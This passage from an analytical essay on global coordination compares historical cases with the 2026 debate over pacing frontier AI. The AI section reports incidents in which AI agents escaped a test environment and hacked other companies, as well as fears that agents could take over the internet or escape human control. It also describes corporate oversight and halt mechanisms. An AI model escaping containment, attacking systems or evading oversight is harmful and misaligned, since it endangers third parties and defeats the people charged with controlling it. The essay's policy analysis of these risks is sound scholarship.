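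The two levels also make possible a kind of broken promise that single-actor models leave out. Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, where a government breaks a deal for its own gain, from involuntary defection, where a leader can't get the deal ratified. President Woodrow Wilson, for example, helped design the League of Nations and wanted the United States to join, but the Senate refused. Penalties for cheating do little to prevent this kind of failure, because the leader already wants to keep the promise.

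Disagreement within a government can also make international agreement easier. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy, and the United States promised to let its domestic oil price rise to the world level. Some officials in each government already wanted their own country to do this but had been losing the argument, and foreign pressure helped them win. An analyst who modeled each country as a single actor with settled preferences would have missed the possibility of this deal.

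Milne (2011), in *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations*, uses new archival research to challenge Putnam's theory, including the idea that leaders pursue a single goal in negotiations abroad. The Vietnam talks also show that domestic and international negotiations are not always separate. Richard Nixon's presidential campaign secretly encouraged South Vietnam to hold out for a better deal under a Nixon administration. An opposition that can talk directly to a foreign government can obstruct an agreement before it reaches a legislature for ratification.

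### A defence of the rational state

John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato argue in *How States Think* (2023) that most states are rational most of the time. They reject the standard definition of rationality as maximising expected utility, because leaders in world politics rarely know the probabilities. Instead, they consider a state rational if its policy rests on a credible theory of how the world works and its government chose that policy through deliberation. A credible theory has realistic assumptions, sound logic and supporting evidence. In deliberation, the main policymakers debate the options frankly before someone makes the final choice.

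Mearsheimer and Rosato don't require a decision to succeed for it to count as rational. They count the American handling of the missile crisis as rational, but also Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor and Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941. Admiral Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had warned that he could expect victories for only six months to a year. Mearsheimer and Rosato argue that Japan's leaders believed an American oil embargo would otherwise slowly strangle the country, and chose a terrible gamble after careful discussion. They consider the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 irrational because its planners relied on discredited ideas about spreading democracy by force and shut down debate.

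Critics mostly reply that the test is too easy to pass. Several credible theories usually exist, and they can be used to justify opposite policies. A government might have one credible theory for building a dangerous weapon before its rival does and another for negotiating. If both choices are rational, calling the state rational doesn't predict what it will do. The planner models of existential risk require much more, including consistent goals and a probability for each outcome.

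Political psychologists add that leaders may adopt whichever theory justifies what they already want, and that lively debate does not necessarily correct this. In experiments by Kertzer and colleagues, groups were just as prone to hawkish biases as individuals. The evidence for deliberation may also make it look better than it was. Allison complained that memoirs of the missile crisis presented the president's advisers as a unified group of equals and played down the bargaining.

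This defence of state rationality is still useful against the claim that any disastrous policy must have come from a foolish or divided government. But it treats each state, not the world as a whole, as a rational actor. Japan and the United States both acted rationally in 1941 by its standard, and their decisions led to a war that a single planner for the two countries would have avoided.

### The Baruch Plan

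Governments have sometimes tried to make one decision for the whole world. Four such attempts had very different results. For each, we can ask how many actors had to agree, whether a government did better by not cooperating, whether others could detect cheating, and whether domestic groups could block the plan.

In June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for atomic energy to a new United Nations commission. An international authority would own or control every dangerous atomic activity in the world, starting with the uranium mines. This was meant to make cheating easier to recognise, because any private or national enrichment plant would be illegal and inspectors wouldn't need to prove that its owners wanted a bomb. No country could veto the punishment of violators. Once the system was working, the United States would give up its bombs, of which it then had about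 nine.

The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which all countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss controls. Each proposal left one side exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and abandoned its own bomb project while the United States still had a monopoly. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without knowing whether Soviet scientists were building one. This is the commitment problem that Fearon later described, made harder because the Americans would still have known how to make a bomb after destroying their stockpile.

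The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan for international control of atomic energy in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote was nearly worthless because the plan needed the agreement of only two members, the United States and the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union had not agreed. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949.

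Historians disagree about whether a better offer could have succeeded. Baruch's insistence on removing the veto made it easier for the Soviet Union to refuse, since the United States could usually count on a majority at the United Nations. But Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme the previous year and may have wanted a bomb whatever the terms. American politics also limited what the United States could agree to. A treaty would have needed two thirds of the Senate, and during the negotiations Congress passed a law that sharply restricted sharing atomic information, even with Britain. Stalin faced no such legislature, so nobody in Moscow could block a deal or force him to accept one.

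### Smallpox

Eradicating smallpox required far more countries to cooperate, because the disease could spread back from any country that still had it. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign in 1958, but progress was slow until the World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified programme in 1967. Smallpox was then infecting an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977.

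Vaccination was worthwhile for a country that had smallpox, whatever its neighbours did. Rich countries had already eliminated the disease at home, but they still had to pay to keep it out. In the late 1960s, the United States was spending about $150 million a year on routine vaccination and related measures. International contributions to the intensified eradication programme totalled about $100 million over more than a decade, and the affected countries spent about twice that. A purely selfish American government could have paid all the international contributions and recovered the money within a year of stopping vaccination.

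The remaining problems were easier to solve because smallpox had no animal host and nearly everyone who caught it developed an obvious rash. Health workers could find an outbreak, vaccinate the people around it and check whether it had ended. A government might hide cases for a while to protect trade or its reputation, but it had little to gain from keeping the disease.

The intensified programme met resistance within countries and institutions, but this was rarely decisive. The WHO's governing assembly approved the programme's budget by only a few votes. Ethiopian officials were reluctant to join at first because they feared the campaign would draw resources from malaria control. Some villagers refused vaccination, and teams in South Asia sometimes vaccinated people by force. None of these groups had a strong interest in stopping the programme everywhere.

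The same countries found it harder to agree on what to do with the remaining virus. The United States and Russia still keep official stocks. According to Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who later defected, the Soviet Union was secretly producing smallpox as a weapon while it supported the eradication campaign. Its health ministry and its weapons scientists were working towards opposite ends. The weapons work was harder for outsiders to detect than an outbreak, because foreign doctors could examine patients but couldn't see inside military laboratories.

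### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, agreeing to limits meant to halve CFC consumption by the end of the century. They soon strengthened the limits to a complete phase-out, which rich countries largely finished by 1996. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

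The most important incentive was that some large countries would benefit from acting even if they acted alone. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it $1.4 trillion in benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths, even if no other country did anything. With the whole protocol in force, the estimated benefits rose to about $3.6 trillion. Estimates of benefits over more than a century are not very reliable, but the costs could have been dozens of times higher and acting alone would still have been worthwhile.

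Industry could have blocked the agreement to limit CFCs, and at first tried to. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, began to support international limits in 1986. It expected that it could sell substitutes, and it preferred a treaty to American rules that would have left its foreign competitors free to sell CFCs.

Two other provisions dealt with countries that had less reason to join. Members agreed to stop trading in CFCs with non-members, so a country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to pay for the change. China and India had refused to join without such help, and joined after the fund was created. Treaties usually have either few members or weak requirements, but the protocol avoided both problems because its rules made leaving unattractive.

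Some factories still cheated. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012. They later used air measurements to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions had fallen again by 2019. Detection took years, but a few illegal factories did only limited damage in that time, whereas a treaty on engineered pathogens would have a much smaller margin for error.

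### Vaccines for the whole world

COVAX, an international scheme for buying and sharing Covid-19 vaccines, began in 2020 with a goal like one a single global planner might set. It aimed to distribute two billion doses by the end of 2021, enough for the most vulnerable fifth of the population in every participating country, before any country received much more. More than 180 countries and territories took part.

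COVAX didn't deliver its billionth dose until mid-January 2022, so it had achieved less than half of its goal by the deadline. By the time it closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly two billion doses, but many arrived after the period when they would have saved the most lives. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) estimated that reaching 20% of the population in every low-income country by the end of 2021 would have prevented a further 45% of Covid deaths there.

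Only one person can use a given vaccine dose, whereas everyone shares a stable ozone layer. Governments that could afford to buy directly from manufacturers therefore did better for their own citizens by doing so. By November 2020, rich countries with about 14% of the world's population had reserved about half of the doses that manufacturers had promised to buyers. COVAX had appealed to these countries partly as insurance in case the vaccines they had ordered failed, and they no longer needed that insurance once those vaccines worked.

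COVAX also suffered a serious setback when infections surged in India in spring 2021 and the government held back vaccine exports for its own population. The Serum Institute of India had been COVAX's largest early supplier. Any elected government would have found it hard to do otherwise. Domestic groups could block COVAX without a formal vote because leaders knew what voters would think of sending vaccines abroad during an epidemic at home.

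Outsiders could see most of this happening, because governments announced their vaccine purchases and newspapers reported the export restrictions. But monitoring was of little use, because COVAX allowed its members to make the separate deals that undermined it.

### What four cases can support

| | Baruch Plan | Smallpox | Montreal Protocol | COVAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to agree | In effect, two powers | Every affected country and a few donors | A few producers, then nearly everyone | Rich buyers and countries with vaccine factories |
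| Did going it alone pay? | Yes, a bomb brought power | No, except perhaps for secret weapons | Rarely, after the trade rules and fund | Yes, for countries that could buy or make vaccines |
| Could others see cheating? | Only with intrusive inspections | Yes for the disease, no for weapons | Yes, sometimes after years | Mostly, but few rules applied |
| Could domestic groups block it? | Yes in the United States | They could delay it | Industry could, until it changed sides | Yes, through pressure on leaders |
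| Result | No agreement | Disease eradicated | Production of CFCs nearly ended | Less than half the doses on time |

The incentive to act alone fits the results much better than the number of countries involved. Two powers couldn't agree on atomic energy, while dozens of countries eradicated smallpox. Plans worked without a world authority where each important government gained by doing roughly what a global planner would have wanted, or where the others could easily change its incentives.

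This pattern is only a reasonable hypothesis. Four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible combinations of answers, and four cases can cover at most four of them. The cases also differ in many other ways, including cost, technology and the state of the Cold War. They are famous partly because of how they ended, and someone who knows that an agreement lasted can easily conclude that the incentives to cheat were weak. A fair test would need many lesser-known negotiations, with the questions answered before anyone knew the results.

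A single case can disprove a sweeping claim. Smallpox and the ozone layer show that rival governments can sometimes achieve almost everything a planner would want, so a world government isn't always necessary. The Baruch Plan shows that recognising a terrible danger isn't always enough to produce an agreement. We can't tell from these cases how often such results occur.

For existential risks, the record also leaves out any crisis that killed everyone. Suppose the world went through ten crises, each with a one-in-three chance of a war that most people would survive. The chance of avoiding war in all ten would be about 2%, so ten peaceful endings would be good evidence that the risk was lower. If each war would instead have killed everyone, any historian alive afterwards would see ten peaceful endings whatever the risk had been. Philosophers disagree about how far to correct for this. Researchers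 can learn something from near misses such as the armed fighters over Alaska, but those records also come only from a world that survived.

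## Who decides the pace of frontier AI

The argument over the pace of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, is still unresolved, so historians can't read it with hindsight as they do the Baruch Plan and COVAX. It is also a fairly direct test of the single-decision-maker assumption. If a single decision about pace exists, somebody must be able to make it, it must bind the companies and countries at the frontier, and their behaviour should change as a result. The table checks the main events of 2026 against these three conditions. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, appear throughout.

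| Event | Who could decide | Whom it bound | How rivals responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| US limits on model releases, summer | Federal officials | Anthropic, then OpenAI | No sign that they slowed |
| Employees' statement, 28 July | Each signatory | Nobody | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
| Amodei's call to slow down, 12 September | Anthropic, for its own part | Anthropic, on access for evaluators | Leaders of three rivals voiced support |
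| OpenAI's pause, 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | OpenAI | No sign of a matching pause |
| White House accord, 29 September | The president and six companies | The six companies, "morally", on safety checks | Rivals signed together, with no limit on speed |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Six countries and ten companies | The signatories, on testing and alerts | Google and Meta did not sign |
| OpenAI's proposed capability limits, 30 November | Any labs that agree | Nobody so far | Anthropic disputed the measure |

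### A request that went in a circle

In June, Anthropic argued that the world should be able to slow or pause work on frontier AI, as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus among AI developers that progress may soon need to slow, but that no lab can risk slowing down alone.

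A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The statement had 1,386 signatures by mid-September. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet.

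The statement fits a stag hunt as well as it fits the prisoner's dilemma that Axios describes. In both the mild and the serious versions of the two-lab game, neither lab wants to go slowly alone, but both would sign a statement supporting going slowly together. Which game the labs are in affects what governments would have to build. In a stag hunt, inspections might be enough, because a lab that trusts its rivals to slow down wants to slow down too. In a prisoner's dilemma, that lab would still gain by speeding up, so the agreement also needs penalties.

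The signatories disagreed about whether to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of those he had talked to "don't want a pause". But Leo Gao of OpenAI, another signatory, commented, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the statement, acknowledges in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that its reference to "emerging risks" is deliberately ambiguous. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a critic quoted there, suspects that the public will take the phrase to mean models that sometimes hack other companies, while signatories mean AI that could replace humanity. This resembles the spurious unanimity that Mongin described. The disagreement does little harm while everyone is asking only for an option, but it would matter as soon as somebody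 proposed using that option.

Mowshowitz quotes a count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which the signatories make up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. Senior people signed at a much higher rate. Elon Musk's xAI was absent from the signatories.

The employees had turned to Washington, and others with some power over the pace of AI also looked to somebody else to act. On 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). Eight days later, Amodei called on governments to make other companies match Anthropic's commitments. Before the end of the month, President Donald Trump was praising the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

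### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps build its successors. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger.

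His title uses the same troublesome "we" as much of the writing on existential risk, but his plan says who should act. First, each company gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

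Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. It is the only step that one company can take alone and the only one that doesn't require coordination on speed.

Murphy (2026) reports in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call on the day it appeared. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon did the same. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, calls this a rare moment of agreement but notes that other forces are still pushing for acceleration. A company also risks very little by giving public support if it expects no binding limit to follow.

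The evaluators could still make a later agreement easier to keep. Fudenberg and Koh mention them as a way to shorten the time a lab can race in secret, which allows restraint to survive in more cases. But in their model, it remains an equilibrium for both firms to race however short that time is, so evaluators would not ensure that the firms choose restraint.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf grants that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. The problem would remain even if Amodei's concern were sincere. A rule that slows everyone equally leaves the leader in front, so the companies behind would give up their chance to overtake it. They might reasonably ask for something in return, as the weaker side did in the bargaining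 example based on Fearon's work.

A promise by one company can be fragile. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and critics cited that decision in November when they called the company "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

### OpenAI stops for eleven days

Altman said that the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. The company paused for longer in September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

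The pause applied to only part of OpenAI and to no other company. On 29 September, during the pause, OpenAI launched a range of products meant to make AI more independent, including a new personal assistant. The pause lasted eleven days, about 2% of the 18-month race in Gan's model.

Even much greater restraint by a single lab would have a limited effect in that model. If one of three labs cuts its capability research from 50% to 10% of its computing power, its rivals cut theirs only to 46%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 68%. A moderate rule that holds all three to 10% would reduce the risk to 52%, compared with 57% if one lab almost stops and the others respond as they please.

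OpenAI's pause looks more like an effort to fix its own problem than an attempt to set the industry's pace. The company restarted when it had new safeguards, which could still be useful for a wider agreement. A central system can now cut off a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Any government that wanted to enforce a pause would need companies to have controls like these.

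### When competitors agree to slow down

A single planner for the whole AI industry could slow development without colluding with anyone, but competing companies can be accused of collusion if they support a slowdown. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) also reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

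The suit shows that a binding pact could bring legal trouble even for companies that sincerely wanted one, though it does not establish whether the alleged agreement existed. Amodei acknowledges in his essay that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.

Gan suggests that a court or regulator could distinguish standards for safety or the pace of research from agreements about prices or output. Under its guidance, the US Department of Justice already weighs the benefits and harms of certain joint ventures and shared standards instead of banning them outright. Customers might lose from slower improvement, but they could also gain if labs moved computing power from research to serving them. Gan's model contains no prices, so it can't show which effect would be larger, and Gan doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

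### An accord on safety, with no limit on speed

On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, who called it "morally binding". The one-page text describes four layers of checks: internal controls that monitor what a company's models can do and how well they follow their developers' intentions, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator that examines them, and, above all of these, an independent committee of the company's board. The signatories also agreed to hold regular meetings to work out standards.

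The accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI. Gan therefore argues that it will not slow the race. Each lab can still choose how much computing power to use for capability research, and gains as much as before by getting ahead.

Better safety work could even speed up the race. Suppose the audits make safety research 25% more productive. If the labs kept their old pace, this would reduce the risk of catastrophe in Gan's main scenario from 75% to 63%. But the labs respond to the lower danger by raising their research share from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. Requiring the four layers by law would not change this incentive.

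This conclusion assumes that audits don't affect the speed of development, but in practice they might. An auditor who finds a serious problem could persuade the board to delay a training run. If that happened often, the accord would slow development without containing a speed limit. However, a board that answers to shareholders has reasons not to delay, and a rival is free to continue. Gan acknowledges that the model doesn't measure how well the oversight would work.

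The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* reaches a similar conclusion without a formal model. It considers the safeguards sensible but predicts that a pledge worded with "believe" and "should" will slow nobody down until safety failures hurt companies more than racing helps them.

Supporters see the accord as a first step. Amodei described it to reporters as only "a start". The text allows for later laws, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, also considers the accord a positive step in many ways, but sees it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation.

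Voluntary checks could plausibly make binding ones easier. A law that requires outside audits needs auditors who understand frontier models, and companies that already know how to give them access. Lawmakers could also learn which checks find real problems before making them compulsory. But a voluntary scheme can also take the place of a law. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated the accord as "mission accomplished". Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will stick to self-regulation.

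The audits are more likely to help with pace if rivals see the results. The accord doesn't require companies to publish them, so a company could pass every check without its competitors learning anything about its pace.

### Washington and Beijing

The US government came closest to controlling the frontier during the summer, before the accord. Anthropic suspended all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. These decisions bound the companies, unlike the later promises, though Nolan describes a process with few rules and little transparency.

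The restrictions, however, applied to releases, not to the training of more powerful models. One of the systems that attacked Hugging Face was an unreleased research model, so even a complete ban on its release would not have prevented the attack. They also applied to one American company at a time and did not affect what foreign labs could build.

The government had no settled view of how to use this power. In June, Trump signed an order for voluntary evaluation of frontier models. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), and about two weeks later he signed the accord. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Later that month he told foreign leaders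 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). A company or foreign government that treated the United States as a unitary actor would have had trouble knowing which of these statements to plan around. State lawmakers, meanwhile, were asking for much more regulation.

Chinese official statements also both promote AI and express concern about it. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The same month, the Communist Party's theory journal published an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human control and that an intelligence explosion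 could threaten human survival. But a journal essay doesn't commit the government, and neither the essay nor the planned standards set a limit on how fast AI is developed.

The small gap between the United States and China limits what American companies could do even if they all agreed. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimates that the best model anyone can download, which is Chinese, trails the best publicly available closed models by about three months. Amodei wants an extra year or two, but if American labs stopped and Chinese labs continued at the same speed, the American lead would be gone long before then. Chinese labs might also slow down if they had fewer American advances to learn from, but nobody knows by how much.

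One suggestion in Mowshowitz's post is that the United States and China would be enough to start an agreement. This would make the negotiations smaller, but the Baruch Plan also needed only two powers, and each feared that the other would gain an advantage by cheating.

### Looking for a limit to agree on

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). Even a strict limit would therefore not have applied to the two governments and two of the companies that matter most.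 Rivals could still learn from shared alerts about a danger they might otherwise discover for themselves.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed something closer to a rule on pace, in which labs would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

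Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. A lab could then make its models much better at acting in the world without making them much better at predicting text.

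A single planner could adopt an imperfect measure and replace it when problems appeared, but competing labs have to agree on one first, and each has a reason to prefer a measure that restricts its rivals more than itself. Still, this exchange went further than the earlier declarations because the two companies discussed a specific quantity and one had published numbers.

### Whether anyone slowed down

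Progress shows little sign of slowing so far. On 20 November, the evaluator METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the length of the mostly software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. Google DeepMind's Hassabis had supported Amodei's call in September, but on 18 November the company released its fourth model in seven weeks, as Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

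This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a company may have trained the models it released in November before anyone called for a slowdown. A lab could also have reduced its research over the autumn without saying so, although it would have had a strong reason to announce this if it wanted others to follow.

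## Published strategies: who is asked to act, and what follows if they do not

The companies and governments in the contest over AI's pace mostly reacted to events, but several writers have published strategies covering years or even centuries. It matters who has to carry out a strategy, because one that is right for humanity can still be useless, or worse, for the people who read it.

### Five strategies and their readers

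Bostrom advises moving quickly to AGI and then pausing, but only the advice to pause is obviously addressed to anyone in particular. He thinks that technical difficulty and competition largely settle when AGI will arrive, but that company leaders or policymakers may then have a real choice about when to deploy it. Whoever is leading at the time makes that choice. If rivals move quickly but do not pause, the only effect of hurrying is that the danger arrives sooner.

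Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, ask governments to ban advanced AI worldwide, along with the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. They consider it almost certain that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, including its builders. If every government believed this, the ban would hardly need enforcing, since none would gain by building superintelligence first. But governments don't agree, and on this view a single country that stays out could kill everyone in the countries that signed. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want the signatories to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by force.

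In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, by the forecasters whose judgements supplied Gan's main scenario. They call its strategy Plan A because it is "a recommendation, not a prediction". Under Plan A, the US and Chinese governments agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

Ord's Long Reflection would let most people carry on with their lives while others debated what kind of future would be best. But every group able to take an irreversible step, such as settling other star systems, would have to wait for the answer. A group that went ahead early might decide the question for everyone else.

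In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a country about to gain overwhelming power from AI would frighten its rivals into sabotaging its project, by hacking or, as a last resort, by attacking its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think it already describes relations between the great powers. They advise the United States to keep the threat of sabotage credible, keep advanced chips away from terrorists, and make more of those chips at home.

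| Strategy | Who has to act | What they have to control | If only some comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast development, then a pause | The leading developers or their governments | When a finished system goes into use | Rivals deploy first, and sooner than they otherwise would |
| Global ban | Every country able to host a large data centre | Chips, data centres and AI research | Work moves to countries outside the ban, or signatories use force |
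| Plan A | The US and Chinese governments | Nearly all AI chips in the world | The race may resume with far more computing power |
| Long Reflection | Every group able to take an irreversible step | Their own ambitions, for a very long time | The least patient group decides |
| Mutual sabotage | Each great power separately | The means to find and damage rival projects | A well-hidden project goes ahead |

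Of the five strategies, only mutual sabotage doesn't need rivals to agree on anything, but that doesn't make it safe. It works only if the victim of an attack doesn't treat it as the start of a war, and if each government can tell how close a foreign laboratory is to superintelligence. Confirming what a rival is doing can take time. In 1962, American agencies took ten days to fly over missiles they already suspected were in Cuba.

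### One country that chooses well

Plan A assumes that one country, rather than the whole world, acts as the rational decision-maker. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the plan, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America in this story "makes only good choices". Everyone else follows their incentives, even when that means thwarting America. China therefore needs its own reasons to accept the deal. It shares some fears about losing control of AI, and because it is behind in AI, an enforced tie would improve its position.

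Neither country has to trust the other. Few companies design AI chips and few factories make them, so the two governments can jointly control the new supply. The planners estimate that inspectors could also trace 98.5% of existing chips, partly by using sales records and partly because giant data centres are hard to hide. Those chips go into sites that both sides inspect. The planners then assume the worst case, in which China has hidden the other 1.5% and is training a dangerous military AI on it. They calculate that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage this way, so the agreement has to achieve its purpose before then. In the mid-2030s, the two countries pause at AI about as capable as the greatest human experts and use those systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

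The assumption matters most in the American half of the plan. The commentator Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, courts protect property, and the Senate must consent to treaties. An alarmed president could not simply choose a strategy and carry it out. China would have to become far more open about work linked to its military. Friedman objects that the plan credits each country with the strengths of both political systems.

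Friedman also doubts that the bargain can satisfy both sides. Access to American algorithms and time to catch up would attract Beijing, but Washington might refuse for the same reason. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Alexander describes the countries that host the chip industry, other than the United States and China, as client states on short leashes, but Friedman expects Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to bargain for themselves.

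According to Friedman, the planners individually give their plan a 3% to 15% chance of happening. Friedman also reports that they see a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, which is about how long it has to last.

### When part of a plan is worse than none

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956) that half of a good plan may not be good at all. An ideal policy has many conditions, such as competition in every market and a tax on every kind of pollution. When one condition can't be met, meeting all the others is in general no longer the best policy, and meeting more of them can be worse than meeting fewer.

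Take a monopolist whose factory pollutes a river. Each unit costs 20 to make and does 40 worth of harm downstream, and customers will pay $100-q$ for the $q$th unit. Society should want production to continue until the price falls to the full cost of 60, which happens at 40 units. The monopolist maximises $q(100-q-20)$, and this also gives 40 units. Monopolists restrict output to keep prices high, and here that vice happens to offset the pollution exactly. Now suppose the government breaks up the monopoly but has no way to tax the pollution. Competition pushes the price down to 20 and output up to 80. The net benefit to society, which was 800, becomes

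$$\int_0^{80}\bigl(100-q-60\bigr)\,dq = 3200-3200 = 0.$$

The government has met one more condition of the ideal and destroyed the whole gain.

A partial pause in AI development can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a careful laboratory's AI would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and a careless one's 40%, and the careful laboratory has a 75% chance of finishing first. The overall risk is 17.5%. If a pause binds both and the extra time cuts each risk by two fifths, the overall risk falls to 10.5%. But if only the careful laboratory pauses, its own risk falls to 6% while its chance of finishing first drops to, say, 30%. The overall risk is then

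$$0.3(6\%)+0.7(40\%)=29.8\%.$$

The pause would still have helped if the careful laboratory had kept at least a 66% chance of winning. The effect of a partial pause therefore depends on the size of the lead held by those who comply, which a model with one planner does not include.

Bostrom lists several ways a pause in AI development could backfire. Development may continue in less cooperative countries or go underground. An exemption for national security could push the work into military programmes, with less openness and perhaps less competent safety research. Signatories may cheat, or accuse one another of cheating and come into conflict. Even a failed campaign for a pause could draw attention to AI's strategic importance and intensify the race.

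Other items on the list would also trouble a single planner who could stop only some things. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, a sudden leap could follow. The world would also spend longer exposed to the dangers of existing AI and to other risks that better AI might reduce.

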